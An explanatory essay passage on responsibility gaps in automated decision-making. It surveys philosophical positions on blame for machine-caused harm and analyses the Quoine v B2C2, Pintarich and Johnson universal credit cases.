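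A failure of active responsibility can even close the culpability gap. If the contractor's manager ought to have asked what would happen to people in hospital, we have a reason to blame her for not asking. The same goes for the policy team. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci could reply that it is hard to blame someone for neglecting a duty she never learned she had. That reply is fair for a junior programmer, but less persuasive for the head of a department that stops people's incomes.

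The paper argues that culpability gaps are dangerous in practice because people who can regularly avoid blame for harm have less reason to make the system safe, and victims may be less likely to receive compensation. It recommends designing the whole organisation for "meaningful human control", so that the organisation responds to the right human reasons and someone in it can answer for each outcome.

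### The problem of many hands

The culpability gap in the benefits office arises because so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in 1980.

The usual example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge volume, lists some of the causes. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, and nobody had checked them. The ship was unstable, and the bulkheads on the car deck were not watertight. The official inquiry found that the company was extremely sloppy about checking and management, but the courts did not give anyone a punishment that seemed appropriate.

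According to the Cambridge chapter, this was not a responsibility gap, because several people were responsible and the difficulty was knowing how much each was responsible for. In a true gap, no one would be responsible. Under Da Silva's definition, however, there is a gap if the total blame we can fairly assign to the crew, the managers and the designers still seems too small for 200 deaths.

The total responsibility for a harm isn't necessarily small just because many people contributed to it. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman points out that we don't divide responsibility into smaller shares as more people join in. If two assassins each fire a fatal shot at the same moment, both are fully responsible for the death. By the same reasoning, a policy team that carelessly forgot about hospitals is no less careless because a job centre was careless too. The number of people involved excuses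 each person only indirectly, when it gives them good reason to believe that somebody else is dealing with the problem.

A gap may also arise without many people or any carelessness. Da Silva describes an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit, in which three employees who own a firm must decide whether to cut pay to finance a safety measure. They agree to make the cut if a majority says yes on each of three issues. The issues and votes might be these:

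| Issue | Ann | Ben | Cath | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the danger serious? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Will the measure work? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can staff afford it? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Should we cut pay? | No | No | No | Yes, by the rule |

All three oppose the pay cut because each thinks one of the conditions fails, but the rule imposes it anyway. An employee who loses money and looks for someone to blame will find that all three voted honestly against the cut.

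The committee works like a rule engine with three inputs, except that its members can see the strange result and vote again. If three offices each filled in one field and a program combined the answers, perhaps nobody would notice that everyone who supplied an answer would have rejected the decision. But somebody chose to combine the answers that way and could have arranged for a person to look at the result. So in Pettit's case, the people who answered the questions have a much better excuse than whoever designed the procedure.

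### Does the gap exist?

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Peter Königs (2022) thinks believers in responsibility gaps have not explained when they occur. He counts a case as a gap only if the system's autonomy, its ability to act in complex surroundings without concrete instructions, is the reason nobody is responsible for what it did. He imagines an engineer who builds a self-driving vehicle by herself and sends it out. She can't predict what it will do, and she makes no effort to identify or reduce the risks. The vehicle injures some bystanders.

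She is plainly to blame, although she couldn't have predicted this particular accident. The same would be true if she had knowingly taken a high risk or wanted to hurt someone. Königs concludes that believers in the gap face a dilemma. They can hold that a machine's autonomy excuses even careless people, which is very hard to believe. If they hold instead that it excuses only careful people, they have to describe conduct that would deserve blame if it led an ordinary machine to do harm, but doesn't deserve blame when the machine is autonomous.

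A believer might answer that the conduct is releasing a machine without knowing how it will behave. This is careless when ordinary brakes are faulty, because tests would have revealed the fault, but it may be unavoidable with a learning vehicle, which might develop a dangerous habit only after all testing is over. Königs could say that releasing such a vehicle is also careless unless its benefits justify the risk. The dispute is then about how much care is enough, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that this is still unsettled for unpredictable systems.

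It is much easier to say how much care is enough when a system follows fixed rules. If a tenth of the claimants coded "missed appointment" were in hospital, an official who telephoned 50 of them at random would have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one hospital case. An office that didn't make the calls was negligent, with less excuse than Königs's engineer. If it made them and carried on anyway, it knew what it was doing and has to justify it, so neither case leaves a responsibility gap. If a careful check could not have revealed the problem, the harm begins to look like the loss of the first Mars vehicle, an accident for which we wouldn't normally blame anyone.

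This still leaves open whose job it was to telephone. Königs sets the problem of many hands aside, which is why his engineer does everything herself. Llorca Albareda (2025) argues in *Uncovering the gap* that the responsibility gap in AI is nothing more than the problem of many hands or, if we accept that groups can be responsible agents, a problem about collective agency.

Königs's example of an engineer working alone can test this. Suppose she took every reasonable care and her learning vehicle still developed a dangerous habit. If that leaves a responsibility gap, the gap arises with only one person involved, and the reduction fails. Such a case is harder to construct for a fixed rule. Someone who writes a rule, runs it and handles the complaints relies on nobody else and can see what the rule does. Llorca Albareda therefore seems largely right about simple systems.

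The other option is to treat the group as an agent. The judge did roughly this when he held State Farm responsible for what any of its branches knew. Pettit thinks holding organisations responsible is the only way to guard against gaps in responsibility. Da Silva doubts it will always be enough. A company can pay compensation but can't feel punished, and the company and its staff together may still bear less responsibility than a case seems to demand.

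Daniel Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies the gap for a different reason. He regards responsibility as a flexible set of practices, of which blame is only one. If we can't find anyone to blame for a harm, we may still be able to demand reasons from somebody, and that may meet the need that made us look for someone to blame. A full explanation from an official might indeed be worth more to the hospital patient than the sacking of a programmer.

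Da Silva replies that filling one gap doesn't fill another. If the patient has a good explanation but still rightly believes that somebody should take the blame, a gap remains. Oimann and Tollon think such disputes continue because the two sides start from different theories. Some philosophers believe that certain facts about a person, such as her knowledge and control, make her responsible, whatever anyone thinks of her. On this view, there can be a gap if nobody has the right knowledge and control. Others follow Strawson and start from our practice of resenting and forgiving each other. Oimann and Tollon found no author who held this second view and believed in the gap.

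### Too many people to ask

In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener argues that the real problem is an abundance of responsible people, by which he means people who are answerable, not blameworthy. He holds that a person must answer for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if she was not at fault.

Kiener borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A careful lorry driver runs over a child through sheer bad luck. Nobody should blame him, but we would think him callous if he said that it was bad luck and nothing to do with him. To explain this, Kiener uses John Gardner's idea that a reason we fail to satisfy doesn't disappear. A parent who couldn't take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The driver had reason to avoid hitting anyone, and now that he has hit a child,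 the next best thing is to answer the parents' questions and assure them that he took care.

Kiener applies this to a self-driving car. An engineer, Carol, has programmed it to speed up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a short break in the fog for a clear road. The car's owner, Dan, has bought tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the programming nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Kiener holds that both people must answer for all of it, because each partly caused it and neither caused a separate part. A bigger contribution may strengthen someone's obligation to answer, but even a small one makes them answerable.

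None of this depends on the car's ability to learn. The policy team, the contractor, the job centre and the managers all contributed to the hospital patient's loss, and on Kiener's view she could demand an answer from each of them. He admits that it would be impractical to call everybody to account and unfair to single out a few. One solution is for somebody suitable to volunteer to take responsibility. Trystan Goetze similarly argues, with his idea of "moral entanglement", that computing professionals should take responsibility for their systems even when they are not at fault.

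Critics can object that this still leaves nobody to blame, which was the original worry. Kiener replies that a responsibility gap exists only where responsibility is needed and missing. No one is responsible for the movements of the planets, for example, but nobody considers that a gap. If people answered properly for the harm they helped to cause, critics would have to explain what further purpose blame would serve. Kiener accepts that blame may still be right when an inquiry uncovers a fault.

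This is a good reply where everybody took care. Kiener is less convincing when he assumes that everyone who helps to develop or use a system has a general obligation to guard against its usual risks. An office can divide the work so finely that a clerk's only duty is to enter the right code. It would be odd to say she must answer to the patient for the policy, even though she helped to carry it out. If we excuse people like her, the abundance of responsible people shrinks to those who arranged the work and those with enough authority to change it, and it becomes more practical to ask them all to answer.

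### Does it matter if nobody is to blame?

Some philosophers accept that responsibility gaps exist and are not much troubled by them. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in 2016 that bridges and buildings sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame, and that we accept this if people took all reasonable precautions. They would limit failures of intelligent machines to the lowest level technology allows and keep the risk to each person as small as possible. Any harm that still occurred would be nobody's fault, but it would not be unjust to anyone. Huzeyfe Demirtas similarly argues in *AI responsibility gap* (2025) that such gaps are real but are neither new nor a reason against using AI.

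Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that Simpson and Müller assume an answer to the hardest question, what precautions are reasonable. If engineers decide, they may honestly conclude that they did everything anyone could expect, even though an informed outsider would disagree. But for simple systems, the standard of "as low as technologically feasible" is strict. It would not excuse the benefits office, because a hospital field is well within the reach of current technology. An office that compared its system to a bridge would have to show that it had taken precautions equivalent to an engineer's.

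Königs also argues that responsibility gaps, if they occur, need not worry us much. Marc Champagne (2025) replies in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* that one can't consistently believe in a responsibility gap and be indifferent to it, because calling something a gap implies that something is missing that ought to be there. He is right about how most people use the word, but this doesn't settle much, because Königs could drop the word and say that in some cases nobody is to blame, and that this is acceptable.

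Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, considers the concept of a responsibility gap defective and would replace it with two narrower concepts. An *epistemic responsibility gap* occurs when it is hard to identify who is to blame, and a *control misalignment* occurs when control is not where it should be.

The new terms suit simple systems well. The patient who can't find out which agency entered the code faces an epistemic gap, which good records might close. There is a control misalignment when the call-centre worker knows about the hospital but can't alter the file, while a contractor who could alter the program never hears from a claimant. There was another at State Farm, where officials doubted that Bockhorst had cover while another division sent him the notice. An office can look for both problems before anything goes wrong and without first settling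 on a theory of blame. But Matthias originally worried that there might be nobody to identify, however good the records, and neither new concept quite captures that.

### Could a gap be welcome?

If being to blame is bad for people, arrangements in which nobody is to blame may have some value. Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) defend this idea in *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making*, using a case very close to the benefits office. A government is setting up a scheme to give money to poor people and must decide whether officials or an AI system will handle the applications. Both would make the same number and kinds of mistakes, and some applicants would wrongly get nothing.

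The authors argue that when an official wrongly refuses an applicant, the applicant loses money and the official becomes responsible for a wrong. That responsibility is bad for the official because it can bring punishment and guilt, but they think it is also bad in itself. To show this, they imagine that your daughter Anna and another girl, Dora, are in hospital after a fight. One of them attacked the other, who only defended herself, and nobody will ever find out which. You would hope that Anna was not the attacker, even though it could make no difference to what happens to her. If nobody is responsible for the machine's mistakes, the government has one reason to prefer the machine.

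They consider the objection that automation also deprives officials of the chance to do good. Suppose an official gains 10 points for each right decision about a job applicant and loses 10 for each wrong one. Someone who made two right decisions would score 20, and so would someone who made three right decisions and rejected a fourth applicant out of racial prejudice. Most of us would rather be the first person, which suggests that avoiding wrongdoing matters more than doing additional good.

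Mainz and colleagues claim only to have found one reason in favour of responsibility gaps, which other reasons may outweigh. Even so, their argument has trouble with simple systems. They count simple rule-based systems as "AI systems", but their case assumes a system so complex that the government could not reasonably anticipate how it would respond. A government can reasonably anticipate what a fixed rule will do. The person who approves a rule that sanctions 100 hospital patients is a good candidate for blame in all 100 cases, whereas without the rule 100 officials might have been responsible for one each. Automation may then reduce the number of wrongdoers, but there is still someone to blame for each wrong.

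John Danaher welcomes some responsibility gaps because they can relieve people of the burden of choosing. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) starts from dilemmas in which every option wrongs somebody or sacrifices something important. People can deny that such choices exist, accept the burden of making them, or delegate them. Delegating to a machine has the advantage that the machine will not suffer over the choice afterwards. Danaher thinks that each response is sometimes appropriate, and that delegation to a machine can be worthwhile even if it leaves nobody responsible.

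A hospital with one free bed and two dying patients might reasonably want a fixed rule, so that staff could choose the rule calmly in advance rather than choose between two people in front of them. A benefits sanction rarely involves such a dilemma, because the official can find out whether the claimant was in hospital and, if she was, pay her. Automating the decision would relieve officials of a discomfort that might have led one of them to call and check.

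### What each position implies

Friedman's *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* divides the responses into those that doubt the gap exists, those that accept it without much concern, and those that treat it as a real problem. A position's view of learning machines often doesn't show what it implies for fixed rules. Several of these philosophers wrote only about learning or autonomous machines, so parts of the middle column apply their arguments to a case they did not discuss.

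| Position | A fixed-rule system | A learning system |
|---|---|---|
| Matthias | No gap, because people can inspect and correct the rules | A gap, because nobody can predict or control what it does |
| Sparrow | No gap, because the system has no autonomy that could excuse anyone | A gap, if the system is autonomous enough to excuse people but can't bear responsibility |
| Santoni de Sio and Mecacci | All four gaps are possible, mainly because of how organisations work | The same four gaps, made worse by opacity and unpredictability |
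| Königs | No gap by definition, and careless people are to blame | No gap where people were careless or malicious, and unclear when else one would arise |
| Llorca Albareda | Many hands, or a question about collective agency | The same |
| Tigard | No gap, because other practices such as giving reasons can do the work | The same |
| Kiener | Many people must answer, whether or not they are at fault | The same, often with more people |
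| Simpson and Müller, Demirtas | Blameless harm is acceptable after proper precautions, which are easier to take here | Blameless harm is acceptable after proper precautions |
| Veluwenkamp | Ask whether people can identify who is to blame, and whether control is in the right place | The same, though both may be harder to achieve |
| Mainz and colleagues | Little to welcome, because whoever approved the rule could foresee its results | One reason to welcome a gap, which other reasons may outweigh |
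| Danaher | Delegation may ease a tragic choice, but somebody still chooses the rule | A gap may be welcome when the choice is tragic |

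## How do courts treat a machine that has no knowledge or intention?

Courts have to decide who pays for what a machine did, even if the philosophical question of whether anyone is responsible remains open. Many of the rules they apply depend on what somebody knew or intended. A simple system has no knowledge or intentions, and the people behind it may not have known what it was doing at the time. Five judges in Singapore faced this problem after two companies' programs made a deal at a price that no person on either side had seen.

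### Thirteen trades in the night

Quoine, the defendant in the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), ran an online cryptocurrency exchange. It also did about 98% of the market-making there, which means it kept offers to buy and sell open so that others could trade. A program called the Quoter fetched prices from other exchanges and placed these offers. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the Quoter. The program could no longer fetch prices, so it stopped placing offers to trade ether for bitcoin. Nobody noticed, because the error alerts were off.

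Over the next six days, traders used up the old offers. By the night of 19 April, so few remained that the exchange wrongly assessed the accounts of two customers who had borrowed ether from Quoine, a firm called Pulsar and a man named Yu Tomita. It calculated that, at the displayed prices, they might not be able to buy back enough ether to repay their loans. It then automatically bought ether for them at the best available price.

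That price came from B2C2, an English trading company. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost all of its trading program, part of which worked roughly like this:

```
list the 20 best sell orders on the exchange, ignoring very small ones
add a sell price of 10 bitcoin per ether to the list
work out a selling price from the list and place an order
```

The price of 10 bitcoin per ether normally made no difference, because the market rate was about 0.04 and nobody accepted offers so far above it. When the other offers ran out, the program had little else to use. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin, instead of the roughly 12 it would have received at the market rate. The exchange charged most of the 3,093 bitcoin to Pulsar, which had only about 13.5.

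At 6.15 the next morning, Boonen emailed Quoine with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Quoine cancelled the trades and took the bitcoin back. B2C2 sued because filled orders were irreversible under Quoine's terms.

### Whose knowledge counts?

Quoine's main defence was *unilateral mistake*. A contract normally binds people to what they appeared to agree to, whatever they privately thought, unless one side is mistaken about a basic term and the other side knows it. If a seller quotes a price per pound when she means per piece, a buyer who realises this can't hold her to the quoted price. Under Singapore law, the contract is void if the buyer actually knew of the mistake. If he only ought to have known, a court may still set the contract aside, provided he also behaved unconscionably, for instance through sharp practice.

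At least under the stricter rule that makes a contract void, the mistake must be about the terms of the contract, not just the circumstances. In *Smith v Hughes*, an English case from 1871, a racehorse trainer bought new oats from a farmer, thinking they were old. The trainer could escape the contract only if the farmer realised that the trainer thought he had been *promised* old oats. Knowing that the trainer thought the oats were old was not enough.

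These rules assume that people are present when they make a contract, but nobody knew about the 13 trades until they were over. Quoine asked the court to imagine the traders meeting on the floor of an exchange that night and to consider what they would have known. The trial judge called this artificial, since both sides had chosen to trade through programs, and looked instead at what a real person knew. He reasoned that the knowledge that matters for a trading program is that of the programmer who made it work as it does, whereas for a kitchen blender it is that of the person who puts in the ingredients and switches it on.

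Four of the five appeal judges agreed, at least for *deterministic* programs, which always produce the same output from the same inputs. Such a program does only what its programmer arranged, so they traced the trades back to Boonen. They also said a court should consider anything the programmer, or whoever was running the program, learned up to the moment of the contract. Otherwise someone could discover another trader's mistake and profit from it by leaving the program running.

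The majority then asked whether Boonen knew, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken trader would accept his price, and whether he had set it to exploit such a mistake. They accepted the trial judge's finding that he had not. Boonen had started with a very high price, then cut it to 50 and later to 10. He wanted the program to keep running when it had no data, and to protect B2C2 if something strange happened. He thought a sale at 10 was unlikely, and had not considered customers who traded with borrowed money. To know of the mistake, the majority said, he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events". They did not count his email against him, because the contracts already existed when he sent it. The majority also thought the customers had made the wrong kind of mistake, because it was about whether the exchange would work and not about a term of the contract.

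The trades therefore stood, and Quoine owed B2C2 the proceeds. The trial judge had declined to order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin itself, because its price had risen so much, and had left the amount of damages to be decided later.

This result is easy to defend as a way of allocating risk. Quoine caused the breakdown, and it could have reserved a right to cancel. It had posted a notice on its website about cancelling trades at an "aberrant value", but the courts held that it had not drawn users' attention to the notice well enough to make it part of the contract.

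The test is harder to defend because a programmer who thinks carefully about when somebody might accept an extreme price acquires knowledge that a court can use against him, so he may be safer not thinking about it. The majority limited this problem by counting what a programmer ought to have known and by treating wilful blindness as knowledge. But it still helped Boonen that he had not thought in detail about how such a sale might happen.

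### Lord Mance's reasonable trader

Lord Mance, the fifth judge, would have set the trades aside. He agreed that nobody had made a mistake about a term in the strict sense, so he relied on equity, the more flexible part of the law of mistake. In his view, no reasonable trader on that exchange who knew what was happening could have seen the trades as anything but a gross error, and Boonen's email made this "doubly obvious".

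Lord Mance judged the trades by what a reasonable human trader would have noticed if he had been watching, although nobody was. This differs from the usual question of what somebody ought to have known, because B2C2 was not at fault for having nobody awake. He thought the case was closer to one of actual knowledge, since B2C2 had recognised the error as soon as it looked. He left open what should happen to a company that should have recognised the error but did not.

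His main objection to the majority's approach was that it ignored the state of the market on the night, because it required Boonen to know in advance that every sale at his price would be a mistake. Yet the state of the market made the error obvious. B2C2 was connected to 15 exchanges and could see that nothing had happened elsewhere to explain a price 250 times the normal one. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that people who trade through them do not accept whatever a breakdown produces. The same thing could have happened without any carelessness if a mouse had eaten through a cable.

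The majority answered that both sides had agreed to trade without a last look at the price, so a court should not give them one afterwards. Lord Mance replied that people can always write their own terms for dealing with mistakes, and that the law of mistake developed to give just results when they haven't.

Lord Mance's test works best when the price is absurd. Judges would find it much harder to say what every reasonable trader would think of a price three times the normal one. Resales are another difficulty. B2C2's program had already sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. Nobody argued that these sales prevented cancellation. But Lord Mance would protect honest later buyers, and programs can resell in seconds, so in a busier market a court that followed him might often be too late to undo much.

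### The reasonable person in negligence

Lord Mance pointed out that courts already use objective standards in many areas of law. A well-known example comes from negligence, the law that makes people pay for harm they cause by carelessness. In *Vaughan v Menlove*, decided in England in 1837, Menlove built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages. People warned him over several weeks that it might catch fire, and he said he would "chance it". He cut a sort of chimney through the stack, but it caught fire and the cottages burned down.

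Menlove's lawyers argued that he had honestly used his best judgement and should not suffer for lacking the highest intelligence. The court replied that if the standard of care depended on each person's own judgement, it would vary as much as the length of people's feet. Menlove had to show the caution of a man of ordinary prudence, whether or not he was capable of it. The law has therefore long held some people to a standard they can't meet, even though the principle that "ought" implies "can" is appealing.

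The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes defended this approach in *The Common Law* (1881). He thought Heaven might make allowances for a man born hasty and clumsy, but that people who live together have to meet an average standard of conduct, because such a man's accidents trouble his neighbours as much as if he had been careless. Holmes allowed exceptions for clear incapacities, such as blindness and early childhood.

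The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart worried that criminal courts applying such standards may punish people for what they could not help. A court may ask only whether the accused failed to take precautions that a reasonable person with normal capacities would have taken, and not whether the accused could have taken them with the capacities he had. Hart's worry has less force when the court only orders compensation, because if Menlove does not pay for the cottages, his neighbour must.

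A program can't meet the standard either, but nobody can punish it or make it pay damages, so Hart's worry applies to the people around it. A clerk who has to run a program she can't read may be unable to see a danger that any programmer would notice. Her employer can hire a programmer, so it is much fairer to hold the employer to the higher standard.

### Risky agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue for applying objective standards to AI programs. They worry that if liability depends on intention, people could escape it by having a program act for them. They also hold that replacing a human agent with a program should not lower a person's duty of care.

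Courts already have two ways of handling cases where they can't tell what someone intended. They can ascribe an intention, as when they treat someone who knew that harm was practically certain as if he had wanted it. Or they can ignore intention and ask whether the conduct was reasonable. Ayres and Balkin would use both for programs. They argue that courts should presume that programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what they do. Where a human would be liable only for acting recklessly or knowingly, courts should ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program acted reasonably. Where the law already requires more than reasonable care, such as the utmost care from someone managing another person's affairs, a company that uses a program for the job should owe that same higher level of care.

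Ayres and Balkin argue that the best reason for requiring proof of a guilty mind is to protect freedom. American law, for example, makes people liable for defaming a public figure only if they knew that what they published was false or were reckless about whether it was, because a stricter rule might frighten honest people into silence. A program has no freedom to protect and can't be afraid of a lawsuit, but its designers can be, and that fear might lead them to withhold something useful. Ayres and Balkin think a negligence standard is flexible enough to avoid this, since it requires only reasonable care.

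Ayres and Balkin's proposal contains two tests that can give different answers. Under the first, replacing an official with a program does not lower the office's duty, so courts would compare the program with a reasonable official. In the case of the claimant who lost her benefits while in hospital, a reasonable official would have asked why she missed her appointment. Under the second, courts would judge the program as they judge a product's design, by weighing its risks against its benefits. A program that made fewer mistakes than officials might pass that test even though it wronged her. This one would probably fail both, since a field for hospital stays would be easy to add.

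The proposal also supports both sides in Quoine's case. Ayres and Balkin say that someone whose program makes a contract can't object that they did not know what it was doing, which is a reason to hold the customers to the trades. But if courts judge B2C2's program by what a reasonable trader would have known, B2C2 should lose, as Lord Mance thought.

People accused of negligence can also argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law and autonomous AI agents, argues that developers should not escape liability merely because the harm came about in a novel or obscure way. On that view, the "perfect storm" would be a weak defence. Boonen foresaw an empty list of orders and wrote a rule for it, though he did not foresee the forgotten update.

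### Treating a machine's conduct as intentional

Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that courts should sometimes be able to treat a machine's actions as intentional. They see legal intent as a tool for allocating responsibility, not a description of someone's state of mind. Courts already attribute intent to companies, which have no minds.

One proposal separates three layers to avoid turning machines into legal persons. *Status* concerns who has rights and legal personality, and machines would have neither. *Attribution* concerns whose act or intention something counts as, and a machine's conduct can count as that of the people or company behind it. *Governance* covers practical arrangements such as regulation and insurance.

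They list five factors that favour treating a machine's conduct as intentional:

- it chooses its own means, without a person directing it at the time;
- it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles;
- its design encourages people to rely on it;
- nobody can properly explain its behaviour;
- it works in a risky setting, such as health care, or with vulnerable people.

Most simple systems lack the first and fourth features, since they carry out instructions that people wrote and can read. The second is harder to judge, because a simple system can appear to have it. In one of Gervais and Nay's experiments, an AI agent had to build a piece of server software while the researchers' set-up kept introducing faults. It changed its methods but never switched to another goal in 50 trials. B2C2's program also kept going when its data disappeared, but that persistence came from Boonen, who had added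 the 10 to stop it from failing.

A benefits program may still have the last feature, and also the third if its letters look like an official's considered view. But treating its conduct as intentional adds little. Gervais and Nay want to stop people from blaming a machine's autonomy for what it did, and a fixed rule has no autonomy. They would divide responsibility among those who develop a system, deploy it, build it into other work and rely on its results, according to what each controls. That part of their framework applies to simple systems without attributing intent to them.

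### A letter that nobody decided to send

Judges can also hold that without a human mind there was no decision at all, as the Federal Court of Australia did in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Joseph Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million, made up of about $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest for paying late. His accountant asked the tax office to cancel the interest. A tax officer discussed the request with both men, typed some details into a computer template and sent the resulting letter without reading it. It said the office would accept $839,115.43, a figure "inclusive of" estimated interest, by 30 January 2015. Pintarich's bank lent him the money because of the letter, and he paid on time. The tax office later decided that he still owed nearly all the interest.

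All three judges thought the letter naturally meant that this payment would clear the whole debt. Two of them nevertheless held that the office had never decided to cancel the interest, because a decision of this kind needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The letter was an outward act, but Celantano had not reached a conclusion about the interest. He even believed, wrongly, that he had no authority to cancel so much. The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair but thought such cases would be rare.

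Justice Kerr disagreed. He compared the letter to one that an official dictates and then signs without checking, although it has come back with an error. That letter would still be the official's decision. He would have asked whether the act was part of the agency's normal work and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. He also doubted that such cases would stay rare, because government departments were already using automated systems to make decisions in bulk.

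Under the majority's rule, a decision requires somebody to reach a conclusion, so a program that cuts off benefits without human involvement may not make one. The exception is where a statute treats the program's output as the agency's decision, as some Australian statutes do. A claimant could use the tax office's argument against the agency and say that nobody decided to stop her benefits, but there might then be no decision for a court to review. The majority did not draw these conclusions, and accepted that their general account of a decision might not suit every legal question.

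### Who bears the loss?

| Approach | What the court asks | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Borrow a human's state of mind (majority in *Quoine*) | Did the programmer, or whoever ran the program, know of the mistake or have reason to? | If not, the mistaken side. In this case Quoine had to pay B2C2, whatever it might recover from its customers. If the programmer set a trap, he loses the profit. |
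| Ask what a reasonable person would have thought or done (Lord Mance, Ayres and Balkin) | Would a reasonable trader have seen the error? Did the designer and deployer take reasonable care? | B2C2 gives up its windfall. In negligence, a careless designer or deployer pays, but the victim bears the loss if everyone took care. |
| Deny that anyone made a decision (majority in *Pintarich*) | Did an official reach a conclusion? | If not, the person who relied on the letter, and perhaps his bank. |

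The judges in Singapore could not easily have denied that there was a contract. An English court had explained in 1971 that a car park owner makes an offer by keeping a ticket machine ready to take money, and a driver accepts by putting money in. If a contract needed somebody's attention at the moment it was made, the 13 trades would not have been contracts, but neither would any ordinary automated trade on the exchange.

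If the Australian court had asked how a reasonable person would read the letter, the tax office would have lost about $318,000 of the interest it had billed. That seems fairer to Pintarich, because he could not know what Celantano was thinking, while Celantano could have read the letter before it went out. But the office could cancel interest only on grounds set by parliament, and nobody had checked whether any of them applied. State Farm had to honour its computer's notice to Bockhorst, but an insurer that makes such a mistake gives away its own money, and there is more reason to stop officials from giving away public money.

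The hospital patient would do best if a court asked what a reasonable office would have done. If the court looked only for actual knowledge, she could lose because nobody on the policy team had thought about people in hospital, which is the failure she is complaining about.

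## Is "the system cannot do that" an excuse?

In 2020 four single mothers asked an English court to rule that no reasonable government would leave a fault in its benefits program uncorrected. The government admitted that the program treated them arbitrarily, but argued that changing it would be too difficult and expensive. State Farm had made a similar argument when its staff could not remove Bockhorst's payment from the computer.

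### Two paydays in one month

Universal credit is Britain's main benefit for people on low incomes, whether or not they work. As the Court of Appeal's *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020) explains, a computer calculates each award once a month. It covers an "assessment period", which starts on the day of the month when the claimant first applied. Employers report wages to the tax authority, which passes the figures to the Department for Work and Pensions, so officials rarely need to look at them. For these four women in 2018, the calculation went roughly like this:

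```
start with the maximum award for the household
add up the wages received in the assessment period
subtract the work allowance of £192
take 63% of the remainder off the award
```

The work allowance is the amount that parents, and people whose health limits their work, can earn before their award starts to fall. In a period with no wages the allowance goes unused, and they cannot carry it over to the next period.

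Danielle Johnson served dinners at a school for £472 a month. She applied for universal credit on 31 August 2017, so her assessment periods ran from the last day of one month to the second-last day of the next. Her employer paid her on the last day of the month, or earlier if that was a weekend or bank holiday. An early payment could put two wages in one period and leave another with none. Her maximum award was about £950, which gives these figures for two months:

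| | First award | Second award | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wage in each period | £773.60 | £773.60 | £1,547.20 |
| Two wages, then none | £476.24 | £950.00 | £1,426.24 |

She earns £944 either way, but in the second case she loses £120.96 in benefit, which is 63% of one work allowance.

The court checked the 2018 calendar for somebody with Johnson's dates. Three periods contained two wages, five contained one and four contained none. Losing four allowances cost about £484, close to the £500 a year that Johnson said she was losing. Meers, in *Fatally upsetting the computer*, puts the loss at £1,168 a year at 2020 rates, but that is the full value of four allowances, and the cash loss would be 63% of it, or about £736.

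The monthly swings also harmed claimants. Katie Stewart's awards ranged from £219 to £1,418. Erin Barrett fell about £1,800 behind with her rent, relied on a food bank and twice attempted suicide. Claire Woods turned down a promotion because being paid the higher wage twice in one assessment period would have left her with no award. She also put off a career in the National Health Service, which pays on the last working day of the month, and worked for a livestock auction and a café instead. Her sister, whose assessment period began on the 15th, never had the problem. Woods closed her claim to start again on a better date, but under the rules she got her old dates back because she had reapplied within six months.

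### The government's defence

The government's lawyer did not suggest that any of this served a purpose, but he argued that a system for millions of people needs "bright lines", simple rules that will always leave somebody on the wrong side. If officials had to decide which month Johnson's wages really belonged to, they might have to do the same for everyone else, including salespeople who receive commission for work they did months earlier and builders who may receive one payment for a long job.

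He also cited the cost. The department had spent £1.3 billion on the computer system by September 2018 and expected to need another £1 billion. One official said that solving this problem would essentially mean rebuilding the calculator from scratch, for at least £7.35 million. Staff could correct awards by hand instead, but each correction would take about an hour and a half, and a claimant who changed jobs might need another correction.

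The judges gave the need for automation considerable weight. The High Court had ruled for the women by reading the regulations flexibly, treating the wages received in a period as only the starting point for the calculation. The Court of Appeal rejected that reading "with some reluctance", because the regulations were meant to be applied by a computer, which could not determine case by case what period a payment was for. But this settled only what the existing rule meant, and the minister could still have added an exception to it.

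An English court can find a public authority's decision irrational, or unreasonable, only if it falls outside the range of decisions a reasonable authority could make. Lady Justice Rose, who gave the main judgment, applied this test to the minister's continuing failure to add an exception. She did not have to call the program unreasonable, and it was no defence that the program had followed the regulations correctly.

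She found the bright-line argument weak because the regulations already contained many exceptions. One disregarded compensation paid to victims of the 2017 Manchester bombing. Another created a short assessment period for some people who won an appeal, so that staff did not have to move them back to their old dates. She thought that a narrow exception for early wages would not oblige the minister to make one for builders or salespeople, and that it was irrational to refuse to solve this problem because other people's problems were harder to solve.

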